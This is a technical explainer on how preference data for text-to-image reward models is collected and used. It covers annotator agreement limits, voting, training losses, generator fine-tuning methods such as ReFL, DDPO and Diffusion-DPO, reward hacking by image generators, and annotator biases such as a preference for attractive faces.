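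Even if the two convergence figures are comparable, easier pairs could explain the increase. HPDv3 contains photographs selected for high aesthetic scores, images from recent generators and images from weak ones such as GLIDE. Most people will agree that a good photograph looks better than a GLIDE image.

### The highest accuracy a reward model can reach

Disagreement among annotators limits how accurately any reward model can predict their labels. If annotators split 70 to 30 on a pair of images, a model that picks the more popular image will still mispredict 30% of the individual labels.

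To find the limit, let $p$ be the probability that an annotator chooses the more popular image of a pair. Two annotators agree when both choose it or neither does:

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If all pairs are equally hard, an agreement rate of 65.3% means that an annotator picks the more popular image with a probability $p$ of about 0.777. A perfect model, which always picks the more popular image, would then match about 77.7% of single labels.

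But the same 65.3% agreement could also arise if everyone agrees on 30.6% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Two annotators would then agree on all of the first group and half of the second. Even a perfect model could not exceed 65.3% accuracy, because it too would be right only half the time on the random pairs.

These two cases are the extremes. For each pair, let $d = 2p - 1$, the lead of the more popular image over the other. Two annotators then agree with probability $(1 + d^2)/2$, and the best possible model matches a single label with probability $(1 + d)/2$. Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, $d^2$ is never larger than $d$, so the limit $L$ cannot be lower than the agreement rate. The average of $d$ also cannot exceed the square root of the average of $d^2$, which gives the upper end:

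$$A \;\le\; L \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

Data from Wu and colleagues allow a rough check. With their agreement rate of 78.1%, the limit should lie between 78.1% and 87.5%. When they compared single annotators with the averaged ranking of all ten, the match was 85.0%. So real pairs do vary in difficulty, but in that dataset they are closer to the equally hard case than to a mixture of unanimous choices and coin flips. (If each annotator's own vote counted towards the average, 85.0% is slightly too high.)

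For ImageReward's labels, the highest accuracy a model could reach is between 65.3% and 77.7%. ImageReward itself scored 65.1% on its test set, and Ma and colleagues report 66.8% for HPSv3 and 67.5% for MPS, another reward model. Larger datasets and stronger backbones added little more than two points in two years. The models may be close to the limit, with most of the remaining errors on labels that nobody could predict, or they may still be about ten points short. The agreement rate alone cannot settle this, because it doesn't measure how the disagreements are spread over the pairs.

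The test set makes the second explanation somewhat more likely. Xu and colleagues built it from 466 prompts whose annotators had agreed more with the researchers, whereas the 65.3% agreement rate comes from a separate set of 40 prompts. Annotators who agree more with the researchers probably also agree more with one another. If they agreed at the researchers' rate of 71.2%, the limit would lie between 71.2% and 82.6%, and all three models would be well below it. Repeating the test with ten votes per pair would show how much the models could still improve.

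### How a model can be more consistent than its annotators

A reward model can match the majority's choice more often than the individual annotators who labelled its training data do. Annotators' random errors differ, so they largely cancel out over thousands of similar pairs. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason that HPSv2's accuracy on their test data (83.3%) is higher than the rate at which one annotator predicts another's choice (78.1%). Errors that annotators share don't cancel out, so if most of them overlook extra fingers, more labels of the same kind will only train the model to overlook them too.

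On ImageReward's 778 pairs, the model agreed with a single annotator 65.3% of the time, as often as a second annotator did. By this measure, it could replace one annotator. It is unclear whether the model also predicted the majority's choice better than one person would, because that comparison depends on the doubtful ensemble figures.

In ServImage, a model predicts the annotators' payment decisions correctly 82.0% of the time, although two annotators agree on only 67.92% of images. The gap arises because Ji and colleagues have a third annotator choose between the first two answers when they differ, so one of those answers always matches the final label. On average, an annotator therefore matches the final label on 67.92% of images plus half of the remaining 32.08%, or 84.0%. The model comes close to this figure but doesn't exceed it. A program that rejected every image would be correct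 about 69% of the time.

### What several votes buy

The simplest remedy for careless labels is to ask more people and take a majority vote. If each person chooses the more popular image with probability 0.777, and they vote independently, the majority of three people is right about 87% of the time. The benefit depends strongly on how divided opinion is:

| People who prefer the more popular image | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
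|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 78% | 78% | 87% | 92% | 97% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |

Extra votes add little on obvious pairs. They help most in the middle row, where one vote is often wrong but a few more usually correct it. On close pairs, a majority vote among nine people still picks the less popular image about a quarter of the time. If people are evenly split, extra votes can't help because neither image is more popular.

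A majority vote also treats two kinds of disagreement alike. One is noise, such as a misread prompt, a missed defect or a hurried click, where the same person might well answer differently the next day. The other is a difference of taste, such as a preference for evening light, where people look carefully and would probably give the same answer again.

More votes reduce noise and measure differences in taste more precisely, but they don't remove those differences. If 60% of people prefer picture B and 40% prefer A, a thousand votes will establish that B is more popular, but 40% of viewers will still prefer A. A reward model trained on all the individual votes under the Bradley–Terry assumption would score B about 0.4 points higher than A, which at least reflects how close the choice was. If the model is trained only on the majority label, the 60–40 split looks the same as a unanimous vote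 for B.

All of the agreement rates above compare different people, so they can't separate noise from differences in taste. To do that, researchers would have to show annotators some of the same pairs again after a delay. If people often contradict their own earlier choices, the problem is noise, and better procedures or more votes should help. If they make the same choices again but disagree with one another, a single score per image cannot match everyone's preferences.

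### Calibration rounds

Some teams try to remove disagreement before the main annotation begins. *Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma et al., 2026), a paper on fast video generation, used five professional video annotators to rate videos from 1 to 3 for motion, match with the prompt and visual quality. The annotators first rated a pilot batch of 200 pairs independently, then discussed their disagreements, and repeated this until their agreement stopped changing. During the main annotation, 5% of the pairs were attention checks, and the team discarded all the work of anyone who failed them.

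On 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, Fleiss' kappa was 0.68, with a margin of 0.03. This is far above SoliReward's 0.35 for comparisons of two videos, but the calibration rounds are not the only reason. The team used a formula to derive each winner from the scores, counted small differences as ties, and excluded pairs that had severe defects or in which neither video reached an acceptable level in all three respects. Measuring the effect of the discussions would require a kappa from the first pilot batch, before the annotators had talked.

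Discussion can also raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. It clears up misunderstandings, such as whether a blurred background counts as a defect, but annotators may also learn to give the answer they expect from their colleagues, or adopt the most confident person's view. Kappa rises whether they have resolved a misunderstanding or conformed to the group. That may be acceptable if the aim is to apply a fixed standard, such as correct anatomy, but if the aim is to learn what the public likes, a calibrated team may represent public taste less well than before.

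### Borderline labels

SoliReward makes the task easier by having annotators judge one video at a time, so they never have to choose between two nearly equal videos. They decide whether each video passes or fails on a particular quality, such as whether bodies and objects keep their proper shape. Lian and colleagues then build preference pairs by treating any video that passed as preferred to any that failed, even if the two came from different prompts.

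The method still has to decide what to do with two videos that received the same label. Lian and colleagues treat two passes as a tie and train the reward model to give them similar scores. For a pair with a score difference of $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Two failures do not count as a tie, since one video may have a slightly bent finger and the other a melted face.

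Including ties had little effect on the reward model's accuracy, which was 77.63% without ties, 77.78% with both kinds of tie and 78.27% with only ties between passes. The benefit of ties between passes was clearer when the team used the reward models to train a video generator. An automatic score for the realism of people rose from 0.869 without ties to 0.900 with ties between passes, but was 0.870 when the team also included ties between failures. Lian and colleagues argue that without ties, a reward model can give a few acceptable videos extremely high scores for irrelevant features, which the generator then learns to imitate.

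The rule only makes sense if two videos that pass are about equally good. Two hands with the right number of fingers are equally good in that respect, but two videos can both pass for matching a prompt even though one follows it much more closely. Lian and colleagues recommend checking this for each quality, and leaving out the ties if a pass only means that a video cleared a subjective threshold. Otherwise, agreement is higher with pass/fail ratings because they don't record differences that people can see.

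### Training only on clear cases

To deal with disagreement in HPSv3, Ma and colleagues kept only those voted-on pairs for which confidence in the winner was at least 95%, though the paper elsewhere gives the threshold as 90%. A larger share of the vote does not always mean higher confidence. In one published example, eight votes out of nine (89%) gave a confidence of 0.98, while in another, 94.7% of the vote gave 0.95. The calculation may also take account of each voter's record, as both examples list "capability" scores for some of the voters.

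Only 652,000 of the roughly 1.5 million training pairs had passed the rule. The team took another 250,000 from HPDv2, selecting them with a separate model it had trained on a hand-picked set. The other 620,000 came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney users, and most of these pairs recorded only one person's choice. HPSv3's results therefore can't show how well the rule works. The paper compares training on HPDv3 with training on older datasets, but these differ in prompts and images as well as filtering.

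Suppose, as a simplified version of the rule, that a pair is kept only if at least eight of nine independent voters choose the same image. About 93% of pairs are kept if 95% of people prefer the same image, 37% if 78% do, and 7% if 60% do. The filter removes most of the noise, but it also removes many pairs on which careful people disagree, and it cannot separate these from pairs where the disagreement is only noise.

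The reward model learns from the surviving pairs that a well-drawn face is better than a distorted one, which almost any reward model can learn. Far fewer of these pairs offer a choice between two good pictures in different styles, or between a beautiful image and one that follows the prompt more closely. As generators improve, more of the comparisons that matter will be of this kind. A model trained only on clear cases still scores images on which its annotators could not agree, but to predict how people divide over them, it needs the split votes that the filter discards. HPSv3 estimates its own uncertainty during training, but an estimate learned from near-unanimous pairs carries little information about real disagreement.

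## Training the reward model and using it to train a generator

Most developers still use the Bradley–Terry model to turn preference pairs into scores. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the standard formulation.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly a network's output fits a label, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower it. For a preference pair, the loss is

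$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where the two $r$'s are the scores of the preferred image and the other one. Suppose these are 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69 that a person prefers the first image, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the other image, the same scores would give a loss of 1.17.

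The size of the correction after each pair is one minus the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, that is 0.31 if the annotator agreed with the model and 0.69 if not. Labels that contradict the model therefore change it most, which helps when the model is wrong but does harm when the annotator misclicked.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 1.2 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

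When each pair has one label, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, reaching 0.02 at a gap of 4. A network that can memorize its training pairs will lower its loss this way even when the labels are wrong.

### What a ranking is worth

A ranking of nine images without ties gives 36 pairs, but eight of them (first over second, second over third, and so on) imply the other 28. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine images, so a ranking holds about as much information as 18 yes-or-no answers, and all of it comes from one person on one occasion.

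This matters for testing as well as training. Xu and colleagues split their data by prompt, so pairs from the same ranking could not end up in both the training set and the test set. The test set has 6,399 pairs from 466 prompts. If the pairs were independent, ImageReward's accuracy of 65.1% would have a margin of about ±1.2 points. If each prompt counted as only one piece of evidence, the margin would be about ±4.3 points. The real figure lies somewhere between, so a later model's lead of a point or two on this test is not strong evidence that it is better. (Comparing two models on the same pairs does narrow the margin somewhat.)

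### Overfitting and forgetting

ImageReward starts from BLIP, a network already trained on images and captions. One part of BLIP converts the image into vectors. Another processes the prompt and uses cross-attention to combine each word with the relevant parts of the image. Xu and colleagues added a small network, the scoring head, which starts from random weights and is trained to turn the result into one number.

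The model fitted its training pairs quickly and then overfitted, learning details of those pairs that did not help with new ones. To limit this, Xu and colleagues froze some of BLIP's layers during training, which preserved the general visual features in those layers and left fewer weights in which to memorize individual labels. After trying many settings, they got the best accuracy with 70% of the layers frozen, a low learning rate and batches of 64.

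Ma and colleagues had far more data for HPSv3, and they trained all 7 billion weights of a vision-language model for two passes over 1.5 million pairs.

Training on preferences can also weaken abilities that the backbone already had. Su and colleagues gave models one image with two captions, only one of them correct, and checked which caption got the higher score. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, used without preference training, was right 89.4% of the time on average. HPSv3, which they describe as a fine-tuned version of it, was right 76.5% of the time, although it was better at predicting people's choices on ImageReward's test set (66.8% against 56.6%). However, Ma and colleagues, who developed HPSv3, name the earlier Qwen2-VL as its backbone, so part of the gap may be a difference between the two Qwen versions.

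In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Su and colleagues trained a smaller model on ImageReward's own pairs, and its visual understanding declined too. Training only the last four layers reduced the decline slightly but also lowered preference accuracy somewhat. Freezing layers may therefore reduce overfitting but do little to prevent forgetting.

Su and colleagues blame the form of the training pairs. A score can be split into a part $a$ that depends only on the image $x$, such as its general attractiveness, and a part $m$ that depends on how the image fits the prompt $c$:

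$$r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)$$

When two images share a prompt, a network can often fit the label through $a$ alone, by learning which image is prettier. Pairing one image with two prompts cancels $a$ out, so the network has to use $m$. For the blue bicycle against a red door, the correct prompt might be *a blue bicycle leaning against a red door*, and the incorrect one would swap the colours.

The team built about 37,000 such pairs from existing datasets, without collecting any new ratings, and mixed them with about 120,000 of ImageReward's pairs. The resulting model reached 66.3% on ImageReward's test set, close to HPSv3, and kept far more of its visual understanding.

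### Two ways to allow for doubtful labels

ImageReward's loss does not account for some labels being less reliable than others. Training relies on errors cancelling out over many pairs and on the frozen layers to limit memorization.

HPSv3 gives each image a mean score and a variance instead of a single score. To calculate the probability that a person prefers one image, Ma and colleagues average the Bradley–Terry probability over all the scores that the two images might have:

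$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \iint \sigma(r_1 - r_2)\, N(r_1 \mid \mu_1, \sigma_1)\, N(r_2 \mid \mu_2, \sigma_2)\, dr_1\, dr_2$$

Here $N$ is a normal distribution, and $\mu$ and $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ describe its centre and spread. With the earlier means of 1.2 and 0.4 and a variance of 1 for each image, the probability falls from 69% to about 64%. If the label contradicts the means, the loss falls from 1.17 to 1.03, so a mistaken label does less damage. If the label agrees with them, the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.44, which discourages the network from predicting high uncertainty everywhere.

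Ma and colleagues trained the same backbone with and without the variance:

| Test set | Ordinary loss | Uncertainty-aware loss |
|---|---|---|
| HPDv3 | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| ImageReward | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| HPDv2 | 85.3% | 85.4% |

Three of the four gains are under one point, and a second training run with a different random seed might change them by as much. The gain on Pick-a-Pic is more convincing. Its labels are single choices by ordinary users, so the method could plausibly help there. One limitation is that the method assigns a variance to each image, although disagreement often depends on which two images are being compared. People may agree that a sunset photograph is better than a blurry one but disagree about whether it is better than a line drawing.

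Z-Reward predicts a probability for each score on the annotators' scale. If it assigns 20% to a score of 3, 50% to 4 and 30% to 5, the expected score is 4.1. Jin and colleagues use this average as the reward because a model that outputs a single score would give 4 to both an image worth 3.8 and one worth 4.2.

Most training images have only one human score, so the model has to learn the spread of opinion from similar images. The loss on each image is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the annotated level. If annotators score some comparable images 3.5 and others 4, the average loss is lowest when the model divides its probability between the two levels. A mistaken label then moves some probability to another level without forcing the model to treat that level as certain. The resulting distribution represents the model's uncertainty, which may differ from the real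 division of opinion.

Jin and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it scores an image. One part of the loss trains the model directly on scores, and a second part makes the gap between two images' scores match the gap the annotators recorded. Adding these two parts to an ordinary reinforcement-learning method raised preference accuracy from 86.0% to 89.6%. They then trained a 9-billion-weight model to copy the larger model's output distributions without the reasoning. The smaller model reached 88.6% and needs one output token per score, compared with about 750 for the versions that reason.

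These accuracies are not comparable with the figure of about 65% on ImageReward's test set, because the team averaged several people's scores to make its test labels and left out tied pairs. When the human scores differed by more than half a point, the large model was right 98.9% of the time, so most of its errors were on close pairs.

### Picking the best of *n* images

The simplest use of a reward model is to generate $n$ images and keep the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues had ImageReward and other scorers select from sets of 9, 25 or 64 images, and three annotators compared the selections. The annotators preferred ImageReward's choices to random ones 77.1% of the time and to the CLIP score's choices 69.3% of the time.

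Generating more images per prompt soon brings diminishing returns. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the highest-scoring of 4 images is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean score, the highest of 16 is 1.8 above and the highest of 100 is 2.5. Quality improves less than the score. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 images would be only about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in quality.

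The choice of scorer still matters when there are many images to choose from. Su and colleagues used each scorer to pick the best of 50 images per prompt from the fast generator FLUX.1-schnell. They tested the picks on GenEval, which checks objects, colours, counts and positions. Their reward model's picks were correct for 78.1% of prompts, compared with 75.7% for the next-best scorer.

Ma and colleagues use HPSv3 to select images repeatedly. They first use it to choose the generator that does best on a prompt, then to select one of several images from that generator. They add noise to the selected image and use it as the starting point for the next batch. Over four rounds the average HPSv3 score rose from 11.59 to 12.84, and a fifth round brought no improvement. That measure is circular, since HPSv3 was also used to make the selections. But in a comparison on 100 images, people preferred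 the results 87% of the time over those from the same procedure with ImageReward. With PickScore as the selector, the images became oversaturated, even though nobody had trained a generator on its scores.

Another approach is to have the reward model write a critique and use it to revise the image. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that this matches or beats reinforcement learning on several benchmarks without changing the generator's weights. But critiques and repeated selection both add computation for every image a user requests, whereas with fine-tuning most of the extra computation happens once, during training.

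### ReFL: using the reward's gradient

A reward model is a neural network, so engineers can calculate how its score would change if each pixel changed slightly. This is the gradient of the reward. Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), which Xu and colleagues proposed along with ImageReward, passes this information back into the generator:

1. The generator starts from noise and denoises it for 30 or more of its 40 steps, without recording the calculations needed for a gradient.
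2. At a randomly chosen step among the last ten, it predicts the finished image directly.
3. ImageReward scores that prediction.
4. The training program traces the effect on the score back through ImageReward and that single denoising step, and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score.

The late steps matter because ImageReward cannot reliably score a mostly noisy image. In tests, every image scored poorly up to about step 15, and the scores clearly separated good images from bad ones only after step 30. Always using the last step made training unstable, so the program picks a late step at random. Training also alternates with ordinary denoising of real pictures, to stop the generator from fitting the reward too closely.

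Raters preferred the fine-tuned generator's images to those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons on 466 prompts from real users. The raters seem to have been the researchers, as in the paper's comparison of six generators. The figure was 58.5% on 90 prompts that other researchers had designed to be difficult.

Xu and colleagues also tested RAFT, which repeatedly trains a generator on its own highest-scoring images. Its win rate against the original generator was 49.9% after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Selecting images this way narrowed the training material for each successive round.

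*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar method called DRaFT, which scores the finished image and can trace the gradient back through any number of steps. Tracing it through all 50 steps worked worse than tracing it through only the last one, apparently because the gradients became extremely large. The most efficient version of DRaFT learned about twice as fast as ReFL.

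### DDPO: using only the score

Some useful rewards have no gradient, such as a person's verdict. Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), from Black and colleagues, needs only the score. It treats denoising as a series of random choices. At each step the generator proposes a slightly cleaner image and adds a little fresh noise, so the probability of the step it actually took is easy to calculate. Training then makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. With $x_t$ for the image at step $t$ and $x_0$ for the finished image, the direction of the update is

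$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r(x_0, c) \sum_t \nabla \log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \right]$$

The program replaces the raw reward with an advantage, which is the score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The four bicycle images scored 1.2 (A), 0.7 (D), 0.3 (B) and −0.9 (C), so their advantages are 1.13, 0.48, −0.03 and −1.58. Training would make images like A and D more likely. But D has its colours swapped, and Ines ranked it third and Tom ranked it last, so the reward model's error would make the generator more likely to swap colours.

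Black and colleagues trained on at most 398 prompts and kept a separate average reward for each. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) extended the method to 1.5 million prompts by averaging over each training batch instead. They also limited how much a single update could change the generator. Human raters preferred the resulting images to those of the original Stable Diffusion 2 in 80.3% of comparisons.

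Training a generator without the reward model's gradient can be slower. On a small task with 45 animal prompts, Clark and colleagues' DRaFT, which uses the gradient, raised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which does not. The difference was much smaller in Zhang and colleagues' large experiment, where their method, which also does not use the gradient, took 12.1 hours to converge and DRaFT took 8.4 on the same 128 GPUs.

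### Diffusion-DPO: pairs without a reward model

Diffusion-DPO skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on preference pairs. It adapts direct preference optimization, a method from language models that raises the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones. A diffusion model's probability for a whole image is too costly to calculate, so the method uses the denoising error instead. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, set out the loss for this family of methods, which in simplified notation is

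$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[(e^{\text{ref}}_{\text{better}} - e_{\text{better}}) - (e^{\text{ref}}_{\text{worse}} - e_{\text{worse}})\big]\Big)$$

Here $e$ is the denoising error of the generator being trained, $e^{\text{ref}}$ is the error of a frozen copy of the original generator, and $\beta$ sets how much a difference in error counts. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with each image's score replaced by the generator's improvement over the frozen copy in denoising that image.

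Training the generator directly on the labels avoids the risk that a reward model will overfit to them, but it leaves no way to score new images. Best-of-*n* selection is therefore impossible, and the generator learns only from the images in the dataset, even after its own output has changed.

The loss can also fall when the generator gets worse at denoising both images, as long as it gets worse faster on the rejected one. Han and colleagues argue that this pushes a generator towards images unlike any it learned to make. They add a term that keeps the error on preferred images low. On an artificial test problem, their method scored 0.899, compared with 0.629 for the version they set out to improve. A much simpler fix, adding ordinary training on the preferred images, achieved most of that gain, with a score of 0.857.

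### Reward hacking

A generator can raise its score without making better images because the score reflects both image quality and the reward model's errors. Training on annotators' comparisons corrects the largest errors on images like those in the training pairs. But fine-tuning changes the images the generator makes, and no annotator has compared the new ones, so large errors may remain on them. Fine-tuning reinforces any update that raises the score, whether it improves the image or exploits an error. As real improvements become harder to find, further gains in the score therefore come increasingly from errors.

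Clark and colleagues trained a generator to raise an aesthetic score, using the names of 45 animals as prompts. The pictures improved at first, but then the generator began producing nearly identical high-scoring images. In a larger run that combined three scorers, the generator sometimes added elaborate detail when the prompt called for a simple style. HPSv3 can cause a similar problem. Given a prompt for a flat vector logo on a white background, one generator that Su and colleagues trained with HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background.

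Zhang and colleagues compared five methods, all trained on ImageReward's scores. Higher scores did not reliably mean that people preferred the images:

| Method | ImageReward score | Rank by people |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 1.290 | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.845 | 1 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 2 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.30. It was 1.00 in Xu and colleagues' comparison of six generators, none of which had been trained on ImageReward. Five or six items are too few for a precise comparison, but a drop is expected when a generator is trained to raise the score used to evaluate it.

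Zhang and colleagues suggest that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to hacking because they use the reward's gradient directly. Their experiment can't establish this, because they reimplemented the competing methods and trained them until their scores stopped rising, and a shorter run of ReFL might have looked better to people. Reward-weighted training, which gives high-scoring images more weight, came second in this experiment but did worse than the original generator in Xu and colleagues' test, so rankings of these methods seem to depend a good deal on how each team sets them up.

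*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports reward hacking in Janus-Pro, a generator that builds images piece by piece instead of denoising them. Training with HPSv2 produced vivid, oversaturated pictures and lowered scores for getting objects and positions right. Training with an object detector improved those scores but made the pictures less attractive. Every reward tested produced distorted objects, duplicated limbs or merged bodies.

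To find out why, they collected 202 pairs in which people had identified one image with such faults and one without. HPSv2 scored the faultless image higher in 53% of pairs, hardly better than guessing. ImageReward did so in 68% and a widely used aesthetic score in 42%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Training a generator on these rewards therefore does little to discourage faults such as a melted racket or an extra arm.

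### Countermeasures and their limits

The usual defence is regularization, which penalizes the generator for drifting from the original. In theory, the optimal generator under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each image by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the reward model overrates an image by 1 point, that image becomes 2.7 times as likely as it should be when $\beta$ is 1, and 148 times when $\beta$ is 0.2. A stronger penalty reduces this error, but it holds back real improvements by the same factor.

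Clark and colleagues compared three ways to limit the drift, using HPSv2 as the training reward and PickScore as a held-out scorer. The first two were a penalty of this kind and stopping training early. The third, which worked best, stores the changes from fine-tuning separately from the original weights and shrinks them after training, which moves the generator part of the way back. Engineers can choose how much to shrink them after a single training run. None of the three corrects the reward model, and *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) makes the same objection to early stopping.

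Attempts to force variety did not work well. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off as much as 95% of the aesthetic scorer's units during training, and the generator still collapsed. A bonus for differences between images increased variety but made the images overly stylized.

A held-out scorer can reveal reward hacking if its errors differ from the reward model's. In Hong and colleagues' runs, PickScore and two other held-out measures gave a useful warning by showing no consistent improvement while the training rewards rose. But PickScore and HPSv2 are both versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences, so they probably share some weaknesses. If neither detects extra fingers, for example, both scores can rise while the hands get worse.

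Combining several rewards has the same limitation, because averaging scores can't remove an error that all of them share. When Hong and colleagues trained with HPSv2 and the object detector together, the gains were steadier and more moderate, but the oversaturation and distorted objects remained.

New human judgments can help show whether a generator has improved or merely learned to exploit the reward model. Jin and colleagues trained a generator on Z-Reward's four scores, then had professional annotators compare its images with the original generator's on 400 new prompts. The share of prompts on which the new image was better exceeded the share on which it was worse by 41.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that the generator had not merely exploited the scores, although the team supplied both the prompts and the annotators.

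New labels can also correct the reward. Hong and colleagues built an additional reward, ArtifactReward, without retraining a network. They used about 200 generated images, some with visible faults and some without. A program started with a simple question about unrealistic artifacts and repeatedly rewrote it until a vision-language model's answers fitted the labels better. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no". It favoured the faultless image in 80% of the 202 pairs, though this figure is too high if the images used to refine the question came from the same set.

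Adding ArtifactReward to the training of the larger version of Janus-Pro made its images more realistic, as scored by GPT-4o. The realism score was 0.547 for the original generator, 0.475 after training with HPSv2 alone, and 0.661 after training with both reward models. The aesthetic score fell from 0.653 to 0.582, partly because the colours became less exaggerated. ArtifactReward still chose the wrong image in 39 of the 202 pairs, so with longer training the generator could learn to exploit its errors too, and correcting them would require another batch of labels.

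## Biases that annotators pass on to the reward model

Extra votes cancel annotators' random errors, but if most annotators share a bias, extra votes only make it more certain to end up in the label. Suppose one portrait is slightly better drawn and another shows a more attractive face, and attractiveness sways enough people that 60% choose the worse drawing. A single vote then gives the wrong label 60% of the time, and a majority of 101 people about 98% of the time. (The label is wrong only as a judgment of the drawing. As a record of which portrait people like better, it is correct.)

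The usual quality checks can't detect a bias that annotators share. The bias makes them agree more often, which raises the agreement rate and kappa. A reward model that has learned the bias predicts their other labels better, which raises its preference accuracy. To find the bias, researchers need information beyond the labels. For example, they can compare photographs of similar quality or change only one feature of an image.

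### Where shared biases come from

Annotators bring the tastes of their own group. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Mingyang Xu, 2026) summarises an audit by Taylor and colleagues of the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network that scores images without a prompt. The predictor learned mainly from photographs, and most of the raters were English-speaking photographers or Western AI enthusiasts. Taylor and colleagues concluded that it "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism". Hiring tests can narrow the range of tastes further. ImageReward's test, for instance, screened out applicants who often disagreed with the researchers.

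Instructions determine which of an annotator's reactions should count. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, compare the instructions used for several datasets. Pick-a-Pic's users clicked the image they personally preferred. The instructions for HPSv2's data included personal aesthetic appeal alongside image quality and the match with the prompt. ImageReward's instructions, which covered prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, put the least weight on personal taste.

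The choice of prompts determines which subjects a reward model learns to judge. People and art dominate ImageReward's prompts, while animals make up less than 5%. The model therefore has fewer examples of rare subjects to learn from, though common subjects don't score higher just for being common, because both images in a pair come from the same prompt. The rating rules may also suit some subjects badly. Images for abstract prompts received the lowest average scores of any category. Xu and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion handles vague prompts poorly. Another possible reason is that their fidelity standard, which covers whether things have the right shape, makes little sense for an abstract picture.

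Even unbiased annotators can produce a biased dataset if the generator draws some groups of people worse than others. Suppose it spoils 10% of its faces from group A and 30% of its faces from group B. The annotators care only about spoiled faces, and they choose at random when both images are equally good or bad. When a pair contains one face from each group, they will pick the face from group A 60% of the time. If the faults are hard for the reward model to detect but the group is easy to recognize, the model can lower its training loss by scoring group A higher.

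### Attractive faces and image quality

Mannering and colleagues tested whether a face's attractiveness affects how people judge the quality of an image. They recruited 51 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed the responses of 47. These participants were not trained annotators. Each ranked the faces in 20 sets of four, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference". The researchers told participants that AI had generated all the faces, but half were real photographs of celebrities. Participants then rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness.

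The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, so flaws in generated images could not affect the result. Participants tended to rank the photograph with the more attractive face higher, whether they were judging fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger under the aesthetic wording, but the evidence for this difference is much weaker than the evidence for the effect itself (p = 0.028 in a one-sided test, which would be about 0.056 in a two-sided test).

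The order of the tasks is a problem for both results. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have rated a face highly because they had already put it first. The photographs may also have differed in quality. Mannering and colleagues checked that none carried the label "blurry", but flattering light can make both a face and a photograph look better.

Public leaderboards such as LMArena show visitors images from two generators and convert their votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. To see how the bias could affect such a leaderboard, the researchers used the participants' choices to simulate a contest between photographs and generated faces. When the less attractive photograph from each set competed against the more attractive generated face, the generated faces finished about 124 points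 ahead on average over 10,000 simulated runs, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of the comparisons. When the more attractive photographs competed against the less attractive generated faces, the photographs led by about 12 points.

The published margin of ±0.6 points covers only the random order of the matches, not how much the result would change with 47 different people. Mannering and colleagues call the contest a constructed scenario. It shows that a generator could rank higher on a leaderboard by producing prettier faces, but it does not measure how much this effect has distorted any existing leaderboard.

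### The same bias in reward models

To look for bias in reward models, Mannering and colleagues took 100 celebrity photographs and used an editing network to strengthen or weaken one of 40 traits at a time, including attractiveness, youth and lipstick. They scored the resulting 16,000 images with the neutral prompt "a photo of a face" and measured how closely the scores followed the strength of each edit.

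| Reward model | Correlation with edited attractiveness | Rank among the 40 traits |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4 |

PickScore and HPSv2.1 are built on CLIP. Attractiveness was not among the five traits with the strongest correlations for CLIP, so the two reward models' bias probably came from the preference data.

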